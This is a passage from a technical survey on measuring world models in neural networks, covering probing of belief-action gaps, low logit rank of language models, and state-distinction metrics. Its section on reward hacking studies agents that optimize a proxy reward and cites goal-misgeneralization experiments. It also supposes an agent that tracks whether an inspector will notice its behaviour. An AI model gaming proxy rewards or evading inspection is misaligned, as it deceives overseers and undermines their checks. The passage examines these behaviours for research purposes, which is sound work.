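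They also used the model's actions to estimate the value it assigned to each state. The belief-action gap is the expected value of the best action minus that of the action taken, both computed under the decoded belief. For example, suppose the decoded belief gives an 80% chance that the goal is to the left and 20% that it is to the right, and reaching the goal is worth 1. Going right then has a gap of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6.

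Over 3,194 decisions, the measurements before and after the model's written reasoning were:

| | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Belief-action gap | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Uncertainty of decoded belief (entropy) | 1.494 | 2.085 |
| Probe finds exact position | 34.8% | 13.1% |
| Probe finds position within one cell | 95.5% | 60.8% |
| Value estimates predict the action | 29.2% | 45.2% |

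The last three rows are for states or decisions held out from fitting. After reasoning, the model's actions matched its decoded beliefs more closely, although those beliefs had become less precise. So the better actions did not come from a more precise representation of the state, at least in the activations that Okcu and colleagues probed.

The size of the gap is less certain. The value estimates before reasoning were barely better than guessing, which would be right 25% of the time with four possible actions, so some of the apparent gap may come from the estimates rather than the model. Okcu and colleagues also fitted the values separately before and after reasoning, which makes the two gaps harder to compare.

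When questioned separately, the model correctly reported in three cases that a wall blocked a direction, yet it still chose that direction. Its preferred action changed 682 times during the reasoning examined, but the correctness of its reports about the current state changed in only 14 of those cases.

Editing the reasoning text changed the model's actions much more than editing its activations did. When Okcu and colleagues inserted a sentence stating that the model's second choice was correct, the model switched to it every time if its probability for the action it would otherwise have chosen was below 70%, and 62.5% of the time if that probability was at least 95%. Adding an activation direction associated with another action produced that action in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as adding a random direction. Replacing the entire state of the last 12 reasoning tokens with one from another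 decision produced the other decision's action in at most 20.8% of cases. Okcu and colleagues had chosen these activations because they showed how decided the model was, not where it thought it was, so whether the decoded beliefs influence the model's actions remains untested.

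## Measurements on language models: the rank of their predictions

A history-by-future table can be built from a network's outputs alone, without the activations that probing requires. *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025) reports such tables for language models with up to seven billion parameters. The tables' singular values shrink slowly but regularly, and different models rely on similar features of history.

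### From probabilities to logits

A language model reads a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives every token in its vocabulary a score called a logit. The softmax function exponentiates the logits and rescales them to add up to 1, which gives the probabilities of the next token. Adding the same constant to every logit changes nothing, so Golowich and colleagues choose the constant that makes them average zero. After a sequence s, the mean-centred logit of a token z is

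L(z | s) = log Pr(z | s) − average of log Pr(z′ | s) over all tokens z′.

The extended logit matrix has a row for every history h and a column for every pair of a future f and a next token z. Each entry is L(z | hf), the logit of z after the model has read h and then f.

This entry depends only on the joined sequence hfz, so the table is still a Hankel matrix. The function that defines it gives each sequence the logit of its last token, whereas the earlier tables used the probability of the whole sequence. An unlikely future counts as much as a likely one, because the entry describes what the model would predict if that future had already happened.

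Mean-centring subtracts an average over tokens, unlike the centring in earlier sections, which subtracts an average over histories. It is meant to keep the entries linear in the logits. For example, with only two tokens, whose logits are x and −x, the log probability of the first is x − log(eˣ + e⁻ˣ), which is not linear in x, but its mean-centred logit is x. In the measurements, mean-centring made little difference.

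Taking logarithms can change the rank completely:

| Source | Rank of probability table | Rank of logit table |
|---|---|---|
| Secretly biased coin | 2 | infinite |
| Coin whose logit follows the count | infinite | 2 |
| 20 random bits, then the same bits again | over a million | about 21 |

For the secretly biased coin, the logit of heads is 0 before any toss, then 0.38, 0.59 and 0.66 after one, two and three heads, and levels off at 0.69. No finite set of linear coordinates reproduces this curve exactly. For the second coin, which has no fixed bias, each head raises the logit of heads by 0.1 and each tail lowers it by 0.1. Two linear coordinates, a constant and the number of heads minus tails, therefore reproduce its logit exactly.

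In the third source, each of the 2²⁰ possible histories at the halfway point leads to a different future, so the probability table has rank 2²⁰. Golowich and colleagues show that one logit coordinate per bit, plus a constant, can approximate this source as closely as desired.

Logarithms also turn products into sums. If two independent sources run side by side, the logit of a pair of symbols is the sum of their separate logits, so the ranks of the logit tables add, while the ranks of the probability tables multiply. The transformers that Shai and colleagues trained on five sources at once similarly needed fewer dimensions because they tracked each source separately.

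For ordinary text, a table of continuation probabilities has almost no low-rank structure. Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank*, point out that any two sampled histories have essentially disjoint sets of likely continuations. For example, a passage about an airstrip and one about a chaplain hardly ever continue with the same 20 words, so their rows in the table barely overlap and neither helps to reconstruct the other.

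### Why the width of the output layer does not limit the rank

The last layer of a language model multiplies a vector of d numbers by a fixed matrix to get the logits, so the rank is at most d if the only future in the table is the empty one. Researchers call this limit the softmax bottleneck.

With more futures, the limit soon stops constraining the rank. Each future adds a block of columns with rank at most d, but the blocks can depend on the history in different ways, so the limit for F futures is d × F. With 10,000 histories and 10,000 futures, the limit is 10,000 × d, but the rank can't exceed 10,000 anyway because the table has only 10,000 rows.

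Even a model with d = 1 can have a very high rank. Suppose its two tokens have logits c and −c, where c is 1 if the future exactly repeats the history and 0 otherwise. For histories and futures of ten bits, the columns for the first token form an identity matrix, so the rank is 1,024. A low rank across many futures therefore comes from what the model has learned, since the shape of its last layer does not guarantee it.

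### The measurements

Golowich and colleagues used four transformers (OLMo-1b, OLMo-7b, Llama-1b and Gemma-1b) and one state space model, Mamba-1.4b. The number in each name is the parameter count in billions. Most of the text came from Wikipedia, and they repeated some measurements on scientific papers, computer code, mathematics and web pages.

The largest tables use 20,000 sampled passages. Half supplied histories of 50 to 200 characters, and the other half supplied futures of up to 150 characters. A history joined to a future therefore usually switches from one article to another partway through. This may make the tables easier to approximate, since a history probably matters less after the subject changes.

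With 10,000 histories, 10,000 futures and a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, the full table would have about 10¹³ entries. The measured table includes only the 50 tokens per future that had the highest probability under the model after that future alone, which leaves about five billion entries. Smaller tables with 200 tokens per future, or with 50 random ones, gave similar results.

The singular values roughly follow a power law, with the i-th proportional to i^(−α). The exponent α is about 0.536 for OLMo-7b and slightly above 0.5 for most of the other tables. For OLMo-1b before training, it is about 0.374.

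### Why one half is the threshold

The squared size of a table is the sum of its squared singular values, the i-th of which is proportional to i^(−2α). If α is above one half, this sum stays finite even for an infinite table, so a fixed number of modes captures a fixed share of it. If α is below one half, the sum grows without limit, and the number of modes needed to capture a fixed share grows in proportion to the total number of modes.

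The following shares assume that the power law holds exactly. They leave out the largest mode, as the fit does.

| Rows in the table | Missed by 500 modes, α = 0.536 | Missed by 500 modes, α = 0.374 |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 24% | 58% |
| 1,000,000 | 40% | 88% |
| infinite | 61% | 100% |

With an exponent of 0.536, capturing half of the infinite table takes about 8,600 modes, and capturing 90% takes about 44 trillion. The rank needed is large, although it doesn't depend on the size of the table.

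It is also uncertain whether the exponent would stay above one half for much larger tables. Golowich and colleagues expect the same power law to hold, because it barely changes between tables of different sizes. But they note that the fitted exponent tends to fall slightly as the sets of histories and futures grow, perhaps because a hump in the first few singular values affects the fit less. The exponent for OLMo-7b is only 0.036 above one half.

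The squared size may also be too strict, because it counts an error in the logit of a very unlikely token as much as the same error for a likely one. Golowich and colleagues therefore converted each low-rank table back into probabilities and measured their Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the model's probabilities, which gives little weight to unlikely tokens. For ranks from 5 to 500, this error also falls as a power of the rank, and the curve is about the same for tables with as few as one-sixteenth of the entries.

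In the follow-up paper, Golowich and colleagues measured the average absolute error in the logits of OLMo2-1b, using 4,000 histories and 4,000 futures that the model generated. The error was proportional to about r^(−0.1), where r is the rank. Raising the rank from 5 to 500 therefore reduces the error by only 37%, and halving it requires a rank about 1,000 times higher.

### Changes during pretraining

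The low-rank structure comes from training. In the untrained OLMo-1b, the KL error also falls as the rank rises, but the curve changes as the table grows. Golowich and colleagues then measured the model during the first stage of pretraining, using a fixed set of about 4,000 histories and 4,000 futures. The error of the low-rank approximation dropped sharply early on, then rose slowly towards its final value.

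They don't identify the cause. The later rise in error doesn't mean that the model got worse. The error measures how far a low-rank table is from the model's own predictions, so a model that ignored the history altogether would have zero error, because its table would have rank 1. One possible explanation for the rise is that the model first learns a few broad features of history and then adds finer distinctions, which require more modes. Shai and colleagues saw a similar pattern in the activations of their small transformers.

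### Features shared between models

Golowich and colleagues also tested whether the linear relationships between the rows for different histories depend on the choice of futures or on the model. For each table, they took the r largest modes. Each mode has a list of weights on histories, and these r lists span an r-dimensional space of features. They compared pairs of these spaces using their r principal angles, which are all 0° if the spaces are the same and all 90° if they are orthogonal.

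This is close to the comparison in the 2026 proposal. The average squared cosine of the angles is the share of one space's modes that remains when we project them onto the other space, counting every mode equally. The capture function makes the same comparison but weights each mode by its squared singular value. Two random 500-dimensional spaces over 10,000 histories would have an average squared cosine of only 5%.

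The first comparison used OLMo-1b with 10,000 histories and two sets of about 5,000 futures. One set was ordinary text, and the other was nonsense made by randomly shuffling the same tokens among all the futures. Many of the cosines were close to 1, far more than for random spaces. In earlier examples, the captured share depended heavily on which tests were in the table. Here, two very different sets of futures gave largely the same features of history, although the sizes of the modes may still differ.

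The second comparison used the same histories and futures for different models. Every pair of trained models overlapped substantially, including pairs of a transformer and Mamba, so the shared features are not specific to one architecture. The untrained model overlapped much less with the others, but still slightly more than expected by chance. Golowich and colleagues suggest this is because even a transformer with random weights gives similar outputs for two nearly identical sequences.

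The angles do not identify the shared features, but the closest pairs of rows suggest what some of them are. Among OLMo's Wikipedia histories, the row for a passage about a Nigerian airstrip was closest to the row for one about a Canadian air base, and a passage about a German submarine was paired with one about a German floatplane. At least some of the shared features seem to be about subject matter. Any competent model of text has to track the subject, so this overlap is weaker evidence of a shared model of how the world changes.

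### The smallest machine for logits

The rank of a probability table gives the size of the smallest weighted automaton. For logits, the corresponding machine is an input-switched affine network, or ISAN, which Foerster and colleagues proposed in 2017 as a recurrent network that is easy to interpret. In the version that Golowich and colleagues use, the matrices may change from one time step to the next. If x is the current state and z is the token that comes next, then

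probabilities of z = softmax(B_t x) and new state = A_{z,t} x.

Each token multiplies the state by a matrix, as in a weighted automaton. The softmax turns the state into probabilities but does not affect the next state, so the update needs no division.

They prove that a model of sequences of length T is a time-varying ISAN with d dimensions if and only if its logit table has rank at most d wherever the sequences are cut into history and future. The proof works like the one for weighted automata, with rows of logits in place of rows of probabilities. An ISAN with fixed matrices can represent the same model with at most T times as many dimensions.

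### Learning a model from its logits

A low logit rank does not make a model easy to learn from samples. Suppose a source emits random bits and then a final bit that shows, with occasional errors, whether the bits at a secret set of positions include an odd number of ones. Two dimensions are enough for this source, because it only has to track whether the number of ones at those positions so far is odd or even. But finding the secret positions from samples is the noisy parity problem, and cryptographers assume that no efficient algorithm solves it.

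The learner therefore needs to ask for the logits after sequences of its choice. The October 2025 paper gives an efficient algorithm for models with an exactly low logit rank, and in the December follow-up Golowich and colleagues extend this to models whose rank is only approximately low. In outline, the newer algorithm has four steps:

1. Start with a small set of futures for each position in the sequence.
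2. Sample many histories and pick a few whose rows, on those futures, can be combined to give almost all the others without large weights.
3. Sample new sequences from the model and try to express the row at every step as a combination of the chosen rows. A linear program finds the weights for all steps together, because errors could otherwise grow exponentially along the sequence.
4. Test these combinations on further futures. If one fails, add that future to the set and start again.

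Each failure reveals a direction that the chosen futures did not cover. If the table has rank d, this can happen only about d times per position, up to logarithmic factors, so the algorithm eventually stops.

The spectral algorithm described earlier fixes its tests in advance, which is risky for logits. A future too rare to appear in any sample can still have a large effect once several rows of logits are combined and converted back into probabilities. Adding futures only when a prediction fails avoids guessing which ones will matter.

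The number of queries in the guarantee is polynomial, but far too large to be practical. For sequences of length T, rank d, a vocabulary of size V and a final error of ε, it is about T¹³d⁴V⁴/ε⁴, ignoring logarithmic factors. With 100 tokens, rank 500, a vocabulary of 100,000 and an error of 0.1, this is about 6 × 10⁶⁰ queries.

The guarantee also requires a much better low-rank approximation than real models provide. At rank d, the average error in the logits has to be below d^(−9.5), which is about 2 × 10⁻²⁶ at rank 500. The measured error is around d^(−0.1), or about 0.5 at the same rank. Golowich and colleagues list this gap as an open problem and do not know whether the requirement has to depend on d. They also ran a simplified version of the algorithm on TinyStories-8M, a very small model trained on children's stories, and the resulting rank-4,000 model wrote clumsy but readable sentences.

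### Estimating the spectra of large models

*Characterizing Predictive Salience via Hankel Spectra*, which contains the 2026 proposal, leaves open whether researchers can efficiently estimate Hankel spectra from black-box queries to large models. The measurements by Golowich and colleagues partly answer this question. They needed only the models' outputs, and one query for each joined sequence gives the logits of all tokens at once. A table with 10,000 histories and 10,000 futures takes about 100 million queries, which is feasible for a model that researchers can run themselves. Such a table gives a stable estimate of the largest few hundred modes.

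The measurement does not give the total rank. The singular values have no gap where the important modes end, and the power law implies that much of the table lies in modes beyond any that a finite sample can measure. The measured spectrum is also that of the logits. The notes allow this because they allow any function of sequences, but it does not give the spectrum of the model's probabilities.

Commercial models are also harder to measure because some services return only sampled tokens. Estimating the logit of a token with a probability of one in a million then takes millions of samples. Some services let users raise the sampling temperature, which makes the probabilities more equal, so fewer samples are needed. Golowich and colleagues also leave open whether samples at the normal temperature are enough for an efficient learning algorithm.

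The proposal mainly lacks the environment's table, which would contain the true probabilities of text. These experiments compare models with each other and with themselves, and no one has projected that table onto a model's features. The true probabilities are unknown and cannot be estimated by counting, because most long histories occur only once in any collection of text.

For the next token alone, a model's predictions can be compared with the training data after contexts that occur often in it. *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026) counted which tokens followed such contexts and approximated the resulting distributions with a logit table of rank 2,560, the output width of a model with 2.8 billion parameters. This approximation was much closer to the counts than even the largest models tested at the end of training. The width of the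 output layer therefore does not explain those models' errors on these contexts, though it might for a larger set of contexts. The comparison covers only the next token, so it cannot show whether the models keep track of what matters for later tokens.

The models in the logit measurements are also small by the standards of late 2026, and none was acting in an environment. There appear to be no later history-by-future measurements on larger models or agents. One later line of work uses linearity in log probabilities to select training examples. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a method by Aden-Ali and colleagues that selects examples according to how much a chosen prompt shifts a model's log probabilities towards the preferred answer. The selected examples influenced other models with up to eight billion parameters, but the experiments did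 not measure the rank of any model's table.

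## What represented and unrepresented parts show about an agent

Four variants of the two-bit example show that an agent may not know what is in the represented part of the environment's table, and may know what is in the unrepresented part. Some weaker conclusions about what the agent knows do hold in general.

In the original example, test 1 depends on b (probability 0.9 or 0.1) and makes up 80% of the centred table. Test 2 depends on c (probability 0.7 or 0.3) and makes up the other 20%. All captured shares below are centred.

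### Using both bits and scoring zero

Suppose a policy goes left with probability 0.8 if b and c differ and 0.2 if they are equal. Flipping either bit changes the policy's behaviour after every history, but its captured share is 0%, like that of the earlier policy that checks whether the bits are equal.

The product of the two tests' centred columns gives this policy's feature, but no weighted sum of the columns does. Longer tests can contain such products. If neither test disturbs the bits, adding a column for the chance that test 1 and then test 2 both succeed raises the captured share to 2.5%.

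A nonlinear comparison does better. *A Spectral Theory of Computation* (Renshaw-Whitman, 2026), a later draft by the same author as the notes, uses canonical correlation analysis, which looks for a function of one set of quantities and a function of another that correlate as strongly as possible. Allowing more functions cannot lower the correlation, so a gap between the linear and nonlinear results indicates structure that linear methods miss. For this policy, the correlation between the environment's predictions and the action probabilities is 0 with linear functions and 1 if we allow products. With few histories, however, a flexible class of functions will also produce strong correlations by chance.

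Something similar happens in networks trained on the board game Othello, where each tile can be described by its colour or by whether it belongs to the player about to move. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work by Nanda and colleagues in which linear probes gave different results for these two descriptions. Either description can be converted into the other if you know whose turn it is, so the difference comes from how the information is encoded, not from how much the network has stored about the board.

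### Storing a bit without acting on it

Suppose a network keeps b in one unit and c in another, but its output depends only on b. A table of its action probabilities captures 80% of the environment but none of c's test, while a table of its activations captures 100%, because a linear probe can read both units.

Renshaw-Whitman describes this as the difference between "present" and "functionally relevant". In the draft, Renshaw-Whitman splits a network at a hidden layer and compares the directions the input writes to with the directions the output reads from. In the example, the input writes b and c but the output reads only b, so the direction for c doesn't overlap with any direction the output uses. So far, Renshaw-Whitman has tried the method on linear maps, small networks and finite-state machines. Transformers violate one of its assumptions because their skip connections let information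 bypass a layer.

An agent may also be storing c for later use. In the T-shaped maze described earlier, the agent needs the treasure's location only at the end of a 50-cell corridor. A table of the policy's next ten actions, built at the start, would not show the location even for a perfect agent, but a table with futures long enough to reach the junction would. *Fruit of Preterition* suggests using this delay to find a model's intermediate work. If a part of the state has no visible effect on the output at one position but affects it at a later one, the model may have stored an intermediate result and used it later. The note reports no test of this.

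Even if c never affects any action, the agent might still be able to use it in a new situation. Offering the agent a bet on c's test would show whether it can, as long as the agent accepts bets and tries to win them. The difference between not using information and being unable to use it matters for the language model with the belief-action gap, which sometimes chose a direction that it correctly reported as blocked.

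### Playing perfectly with a low score

If we exchange the two tests' probabilities, b's test succeeds with probability 0.7 or 0.3 and c's with probability 0.9 or 0.1. The agent gets a reward of 1 for going left when b is 1 or right when b is 0, and nothing otherwise.

| Policy | Average reward | Captured share |
|---|---|---|
| Follows b | 1 | 20% |
| Does the opposite of b | 0 | 20% |
| Follows c | 0.5 | 80% |
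| Ignores both bits | 0.5 | 0% |

The optimal policy captures only 20%, because c's test varies more and is unrelated to the reward. The policy that always makes the wrong choice gets the same score, since the projection ignores the sign of a feature. A policy that follows c scores four times as high but earns no more reward than one that ignores everything.

A low score may therefore mean that the agent has left out what it does not need, rather than that it has a defect. For example, the Three Card Monte player tracks the ace and not the dealer's mind. Talvitie and Singh start from a list of "tests of interest", which they assume a designer or another learning process has already chosen, and require a model to predict only those. If we include only b's test in the environment's table, the optimal policy captures 100% and the one that follows c captures nothing. But when we don't know what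 an agent is trying to achieve, choosing the tests is a large part of the problem.

The variance in a policy's activations can also be a misleading measure of what the policy represents. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained small networks with 32 input bits and two outputs, one for the value of a single bit and one for whether the sum of four other bits was odd. The networks learned both perfectly, but the single bit accounted for far more of the variance in the last hidden layer, and the two largest principal components barely reflected whether the sum was odd. Training the networks on the sum before the single bit narrowed the gap but did not close it.

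Keeping only the largest modes of the activations, as recommended earlier, helps exclude faint directions that a probe can read but the network does not use. But in the networks of Lampinen and colleagues, the same cutoff could remove a feature that fully determines one of the outputs.

### Looking at one bit and scoring on the other

In the examples so far, b and c were independent. Suppose instead that they agree in 95% of histories and that each still equals 1 in half of all histories, so their correlation is 0.9. A policy that depends only on b then captures 0.9² = 81% of the variation in c's test. With the original probabilities, its total captured share is 96%.

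Nothing in this policy depends on c, so it would behave the same way if c were missing from its observations. The score correctly shows that someone who sees only the policy's action probabilities can predict c's test fairly well, but it would be wrong to conclude from the score that the policy responds to c.

Low regret would not show that an agent represents c either. Suppose an agent bets on c's test using b in place of c. It makes the wrong bet in 5% of histories, and each wrong bet lowers its chance of winning by 1 − 0.3/0.7 = 57% relative to the best bet, so its average regret is only 2.9%. Nayebi proves that an agent with low regret must distinguish hidden regimes that call for opposite bets, but the guarantee is weak here, as it is for other rarely drawn tests.

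### Comparing a proxy reward with the intended one

The notes suggest an application to reward hacking, in which an agent scores well on the reward its designers specified (the proxy reward) but poorly on the outcome they wanted. Which predictions matter depends on the reward, so one could compare how much a policy represents of the proxy reward and of the intended reward, and treat a large difference as a warning.

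The notes contain no formula, but we can build one from the captured share. We make a table for each of the two rewards, with a row for every history and a column for every sequence of actions. Each entry is the expected reward from that sequence after that history. We then project both tables onto the policy's features.

Let the proxy reward pay for matching b and the intended reward for matching c. With a correlation of 0.9, the scores are:

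| Policy acts on | Proxy reward | Intended reward | Proxy, bits independent | Intended, bits independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b | 100% | 81% | 100% | 0% |
| c | 81% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| b in one choice, c in another | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A policy that optimizes only the proxy therefore appears to represent most of the intended reward. This is probably the usual case, because people choose proxies that correlate with what they want. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) includes this correlation in its definition of reward hacking. The proxy must correlate with the true reward over the states and actions that some base policy visits, and optimizing the proxy must lead to less true reward than the base policy earned. In the paper's traffic simulation, the proxy is average speed and the true goal is short commutes, and the two go together under ordinary driving.

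Laidlaw and colleagues found that the correlation broke down under optimization in traffic control, pandemic policy, blood glucose regulation and the training of a language model on human feedback. The score should therefore depend on which policy's histories we use. If b and c agree in 95% of the base policy's histories but only 60% of the optimized policy's, the share of the intended reward that the b-only policy captures falls from 81% to 4%. This fall would be a useful warning, but by then the policy is already earning less of the intended reward, and anyone who can fill in the intended reward's table could measure that loss directly. The comparison would be most useful before the two rewards separate, when the correlation makes the difference hard to detect.

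Even with independent bits, the comparison measures an agent's information, not its aims. An agent might follow b to earn the proxy reward and use c only to work out whether an inspector will notice, and it would still capture 100% of both rewards.

### What intervention adds

The most direct way to separate two correlated variables is to change one and leave the other alone. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes agents trained on CoinRun, a video game in which the player avoids obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. "Get the coin" and "go right" therefore predicted the same rewards, and any comparison on those levels would have given them equal scores. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end.

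Placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly reduced this failure, but such a change would barely affect the captured share. If c copies b in 98% of histories and is random in the other 2%, a policy that looks only at b still captures 96% of c's variation.

An intervention can only distinguish between variables that it changes separately. In CoinRun, the agents might have been moving right or heading for the wall at the end of the level, and Langosco and colleagues needed further experiments to favour the first explanation. In a maze game, they trained an agent to reach a yellow line and then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem 89% of the time, so it had learned to follow the colour more than the shape.

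For a policy that accepts artificial records, a tester can also flip a bit in the record and see whether the next action changes. In the following cases, the policy goes left with probability 0.8 or 0.2:

| Policy | Share of c's test captured from behaviour | Change in action probability when c flips |
|---|---|---|
| Acts on whether b and c differ | 0% | 0.6 |
| Acts on b and stores c | 0% | 0 |
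| Acts on b, which correlates with c at 0.9 | 81% | 0 |
| Acts on c | 100% | 0.6 |

Flipping c correctly shows whether the agent's behaviour depends on it in all four cases. This requires knowing which observations reveal c, which is easy here but hard when the agent is a language model reading a long document. The edited record may also differ from anything the agent has seen, in which case the agent's response might be poor evidence of its normal behaviour.

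A different experiment on CoinRun suggests that the agent not only ignored the coin when choosing actions but also failed to represent it. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) trained a second system to decide when such an agent should ask an expert for help. When given the game's images, this system asked for help in 11.4% of the steps with the coin in view and never without it. When given only the agent's internal features, it asked more often without the coin (13.4%) than with it (6.1%), and mostly near ledges. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent probably did not represent the coin. This evidence is indirect, since the second system may have found that ledges were a good enough cue and never learned to use information about the coin. A direct probe for the coin would be a stronger test if it used levels with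 randomly placed coins, because on the original training levels a probe might seem to detect the coin by detecting the end of the level.

### What each table can support

The counterexamples rule out "represented means known" and "unrepresented means unknown", but for three of the four policy-side tables a bound remains.

For the table of action probabilities, the captured share is a lower bound on what the agent's memory contains. The agent's responses to every possible future are functions of its memory, so the best prediction of a test from memory is at least as good as any weighted sum of those responses. If behaviour captures 80% of the environment's table, some readout of the memory, possibly a nonlinear one, recovers at least 80%. The behaviour must also depend on something that carries this information, though correlation may not identify what. The captured share gives no upper bound,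 because memory can contain more than behaviour captures, as it does in the policies that compare the bits or store c without using it.

The same argument applies to the predictions implied by an agent's bets, which are also functions of its memory. The lower bound from bets is usually higher, because a tester can ask about c even if the agent's ordinary task does not involve it. If the agent consistently tries to win, it also cannot use a prediction missing from this table for betting. The aliasing bound gives a related guarantee that assumes only low regret.

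For activations, the captured share is the most that any linear readout of those activations can recover on the chosen histories. Nonlinear readouts may recover more, and the share does not show what the network uses. It can also be lower than the share captured by behaviour. Suppose a network stores c and whether b and c differ, and its later layers combine the two to compute b. If the policy acts on b, its behaviour captures 80% of the original environment, while a linear probe of the stored values captures only c's 20%.

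The table of joint behaviour supports neither bound, since even an agent that acts at random gets 100%.

| Policy-side table | What the captured share bounds |
|---|---|
| Joint behaviour | nothing about the agent |
| Action probabilities | lower bound on what the memory behind the behaviour contains |
| Implied predictions | lower bound on what the memory behind the bets contains |
| Activations | upper bound on what a linear readout of them can recover |

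These bounds assume exact entries. With noisy ones, an estimated lower bound may be too high unless the tester checks it on new histories.

### A yes-or-no measure

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, measure world models differently. They consider environments with a finite number of states in which each move leads to a definite next state, such as a street map or a board game. They ask whether a model allows exactly the sequences that the environment allows.

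We can picture this as a table with a row for each history and a column for each continuation, where an entry is 1 if the continuation is allowed after that history and 0 if it is not. By the Myhill–Nerode theorem, different states of the smallest automaton have different rows. We use the number of distinct rows instead of the rank.

Checking only whether a model's next move is legal is a weak test of whether it represents the board. Vafa and colleagues describe a version of Connect Four in which players keep dropping discs until all seven columns are full. If the board has 1,000 rows, a model that picks columns at random, without representing the board at all, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions. A test must check two discs in succession to distinguish a column with one free place from a column with two.

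They therefore look for the shortest continuations that are legal from one state but not from another, and compute three scores:

- Compression: when two histories lead to the same state, does the model allow the same continuations after both?
- Distinction recall: when two histories lead to different states, what share of the continuations that separate them does the model get right?
- Distinction precision: what share of the differences that the model makes between two such histories are real?

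Three transformers were trained on turn-by-turn directions through Manhattan, using a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. The first was trained on shortest routes between the endpoints of real taxi rides, the second on shortest routes computed after randomly changing the street lengths, and the third on random walks. A continuation counted as allowed if the model gave every step in it a probability above 1%.

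| Training routes | Legal next turn | Probe finds intersection | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest, with noise | 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The shortest-route model found the true shortest route for 97% of new trips. But when the researchers replaced 10% of its turns with random legal ones, it completed only 8% of trips legally, while the random-walk model completed all of them. The scores therefore predicted a practical weakness that the legal-turn test and the probe had not revealed.

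"Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model" also tested language models on logic puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle but had a compression score of 0.21. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so these results are weak evidence about current ones. The 1% cutoff also makes the scores strict, because a small change in probability can turn "allowed" into "not allowed". The method requires a known deterministic automaton, so it can't be applied even to the coin with an unknown bias.

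Vafa and colleagues (2025) test how a model learns rather than what it already predicts. They randomly label each state 0 or 1, fine-tune the model on a few labelled sequences, and check how it labels new ones. If the model organizes sequences by state, it should give two sequences the same label when they lead to the same state, and often different labels when they don't. They repeat this with many random labellings and separately score how consistently the model labels sequences that lead to the same state and how well it distinguishes sequences that lead to different states.

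For a walk along five positions, a transformer that always predicted legal moves scored 0.48 for respecting states and 0.68 for distinguishing them, where 1 is perfect. An LSTM, a type of recurrent network, scored 0.78 and 0.92. Training a transformer on Othello left its score for respecting states at 0.70 and lowered its score for distinguishing them from 0.84 to 0.62. The Othello models tended to group boards that had the same legal next moves. One that was fine-tuned to reproduce the whole board often produced boards that contained errors but still had the right legal moves.

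In their best-known example, a transformer trained on 10 million simulated solar systems predicted the planets' positions with an R² above 0.9999. After it was fine-tuned to predict gravitational forces, it produced a different, nonsensical law for each of five sets of solar systems instead of Newton's law.

The Hankel view suggests a partial explanation. The gravitational force on a planet is proportional to the planet's mass, but that mass hardly affects its orbit, so a table of future positions contains almost no information about it. A perfect predictor of positions would therefore hardly need to represent mass. This doesn't explain why some of the recovered laws also left out the planet's distance from the sun, which can be worked out from the positions.

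### Where the evidence agrees and clashes

Theory and experiment agree most clearly that varied experience matters. Under Nayebi's bounds, the only distinctions an agent has to make are those the evaluation tests. Consistent with this, the random-walk model distinguished intersections far better than the models trained on shortest routes, which rarely saw what happens after a wrong turn. Vafa and colleagues found the same for Othello, where a model trained on synthetic games recovered much more of the board's structure than one trained on championship games. The few randomly placed coins in CoinRun had a similar effect.

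The probe and the compression score disagree most sharply. A linear probe recovered the current intersection from the random-walk model's activations in 99% of cases, yet the model often allowed different continuations after two routes to the same place. Both results can be correct, because the model's predictions may depend on the route taken as well as on the intersection. Such extra distinctions do not lower the captured share, and Nayebi's theorems do not rule them out, since they limit only merging.

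One could look for these extra distinctions by doing the opposite projection, of the model's table onto the true state's features. If a model is supposed to predict the environment, any remainder is an error or a nonlinear use of the state. But a policy, such as the one that compares b and c, can have a large remainder without any error.

The Othello results are harder to reconcile with those from small transformers. The transformer trained on two random bits and their comparison kept distinctions that did not affect the next symbol, whereas the Othello models seemed to favour distinctions that affect the next move. This may be because the experiments measure different things. A probe finds what a network has stored, while fine-tuning favours what the network can most easily reuse. Lampinen and colleagues found that some features take up much more variance than others of equal importance,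 which would fit this explanation, but nobody has yet tested it by applying both methods to the same network.

Black-box measurements of logits show that different language models share many features of history. This may not mean that the models have converged on the structure of the world, because models trained on similar text could also share the same omissions. The two taxi models trained on shortest routes had similar scores on every measure, and both failed after a few detours.
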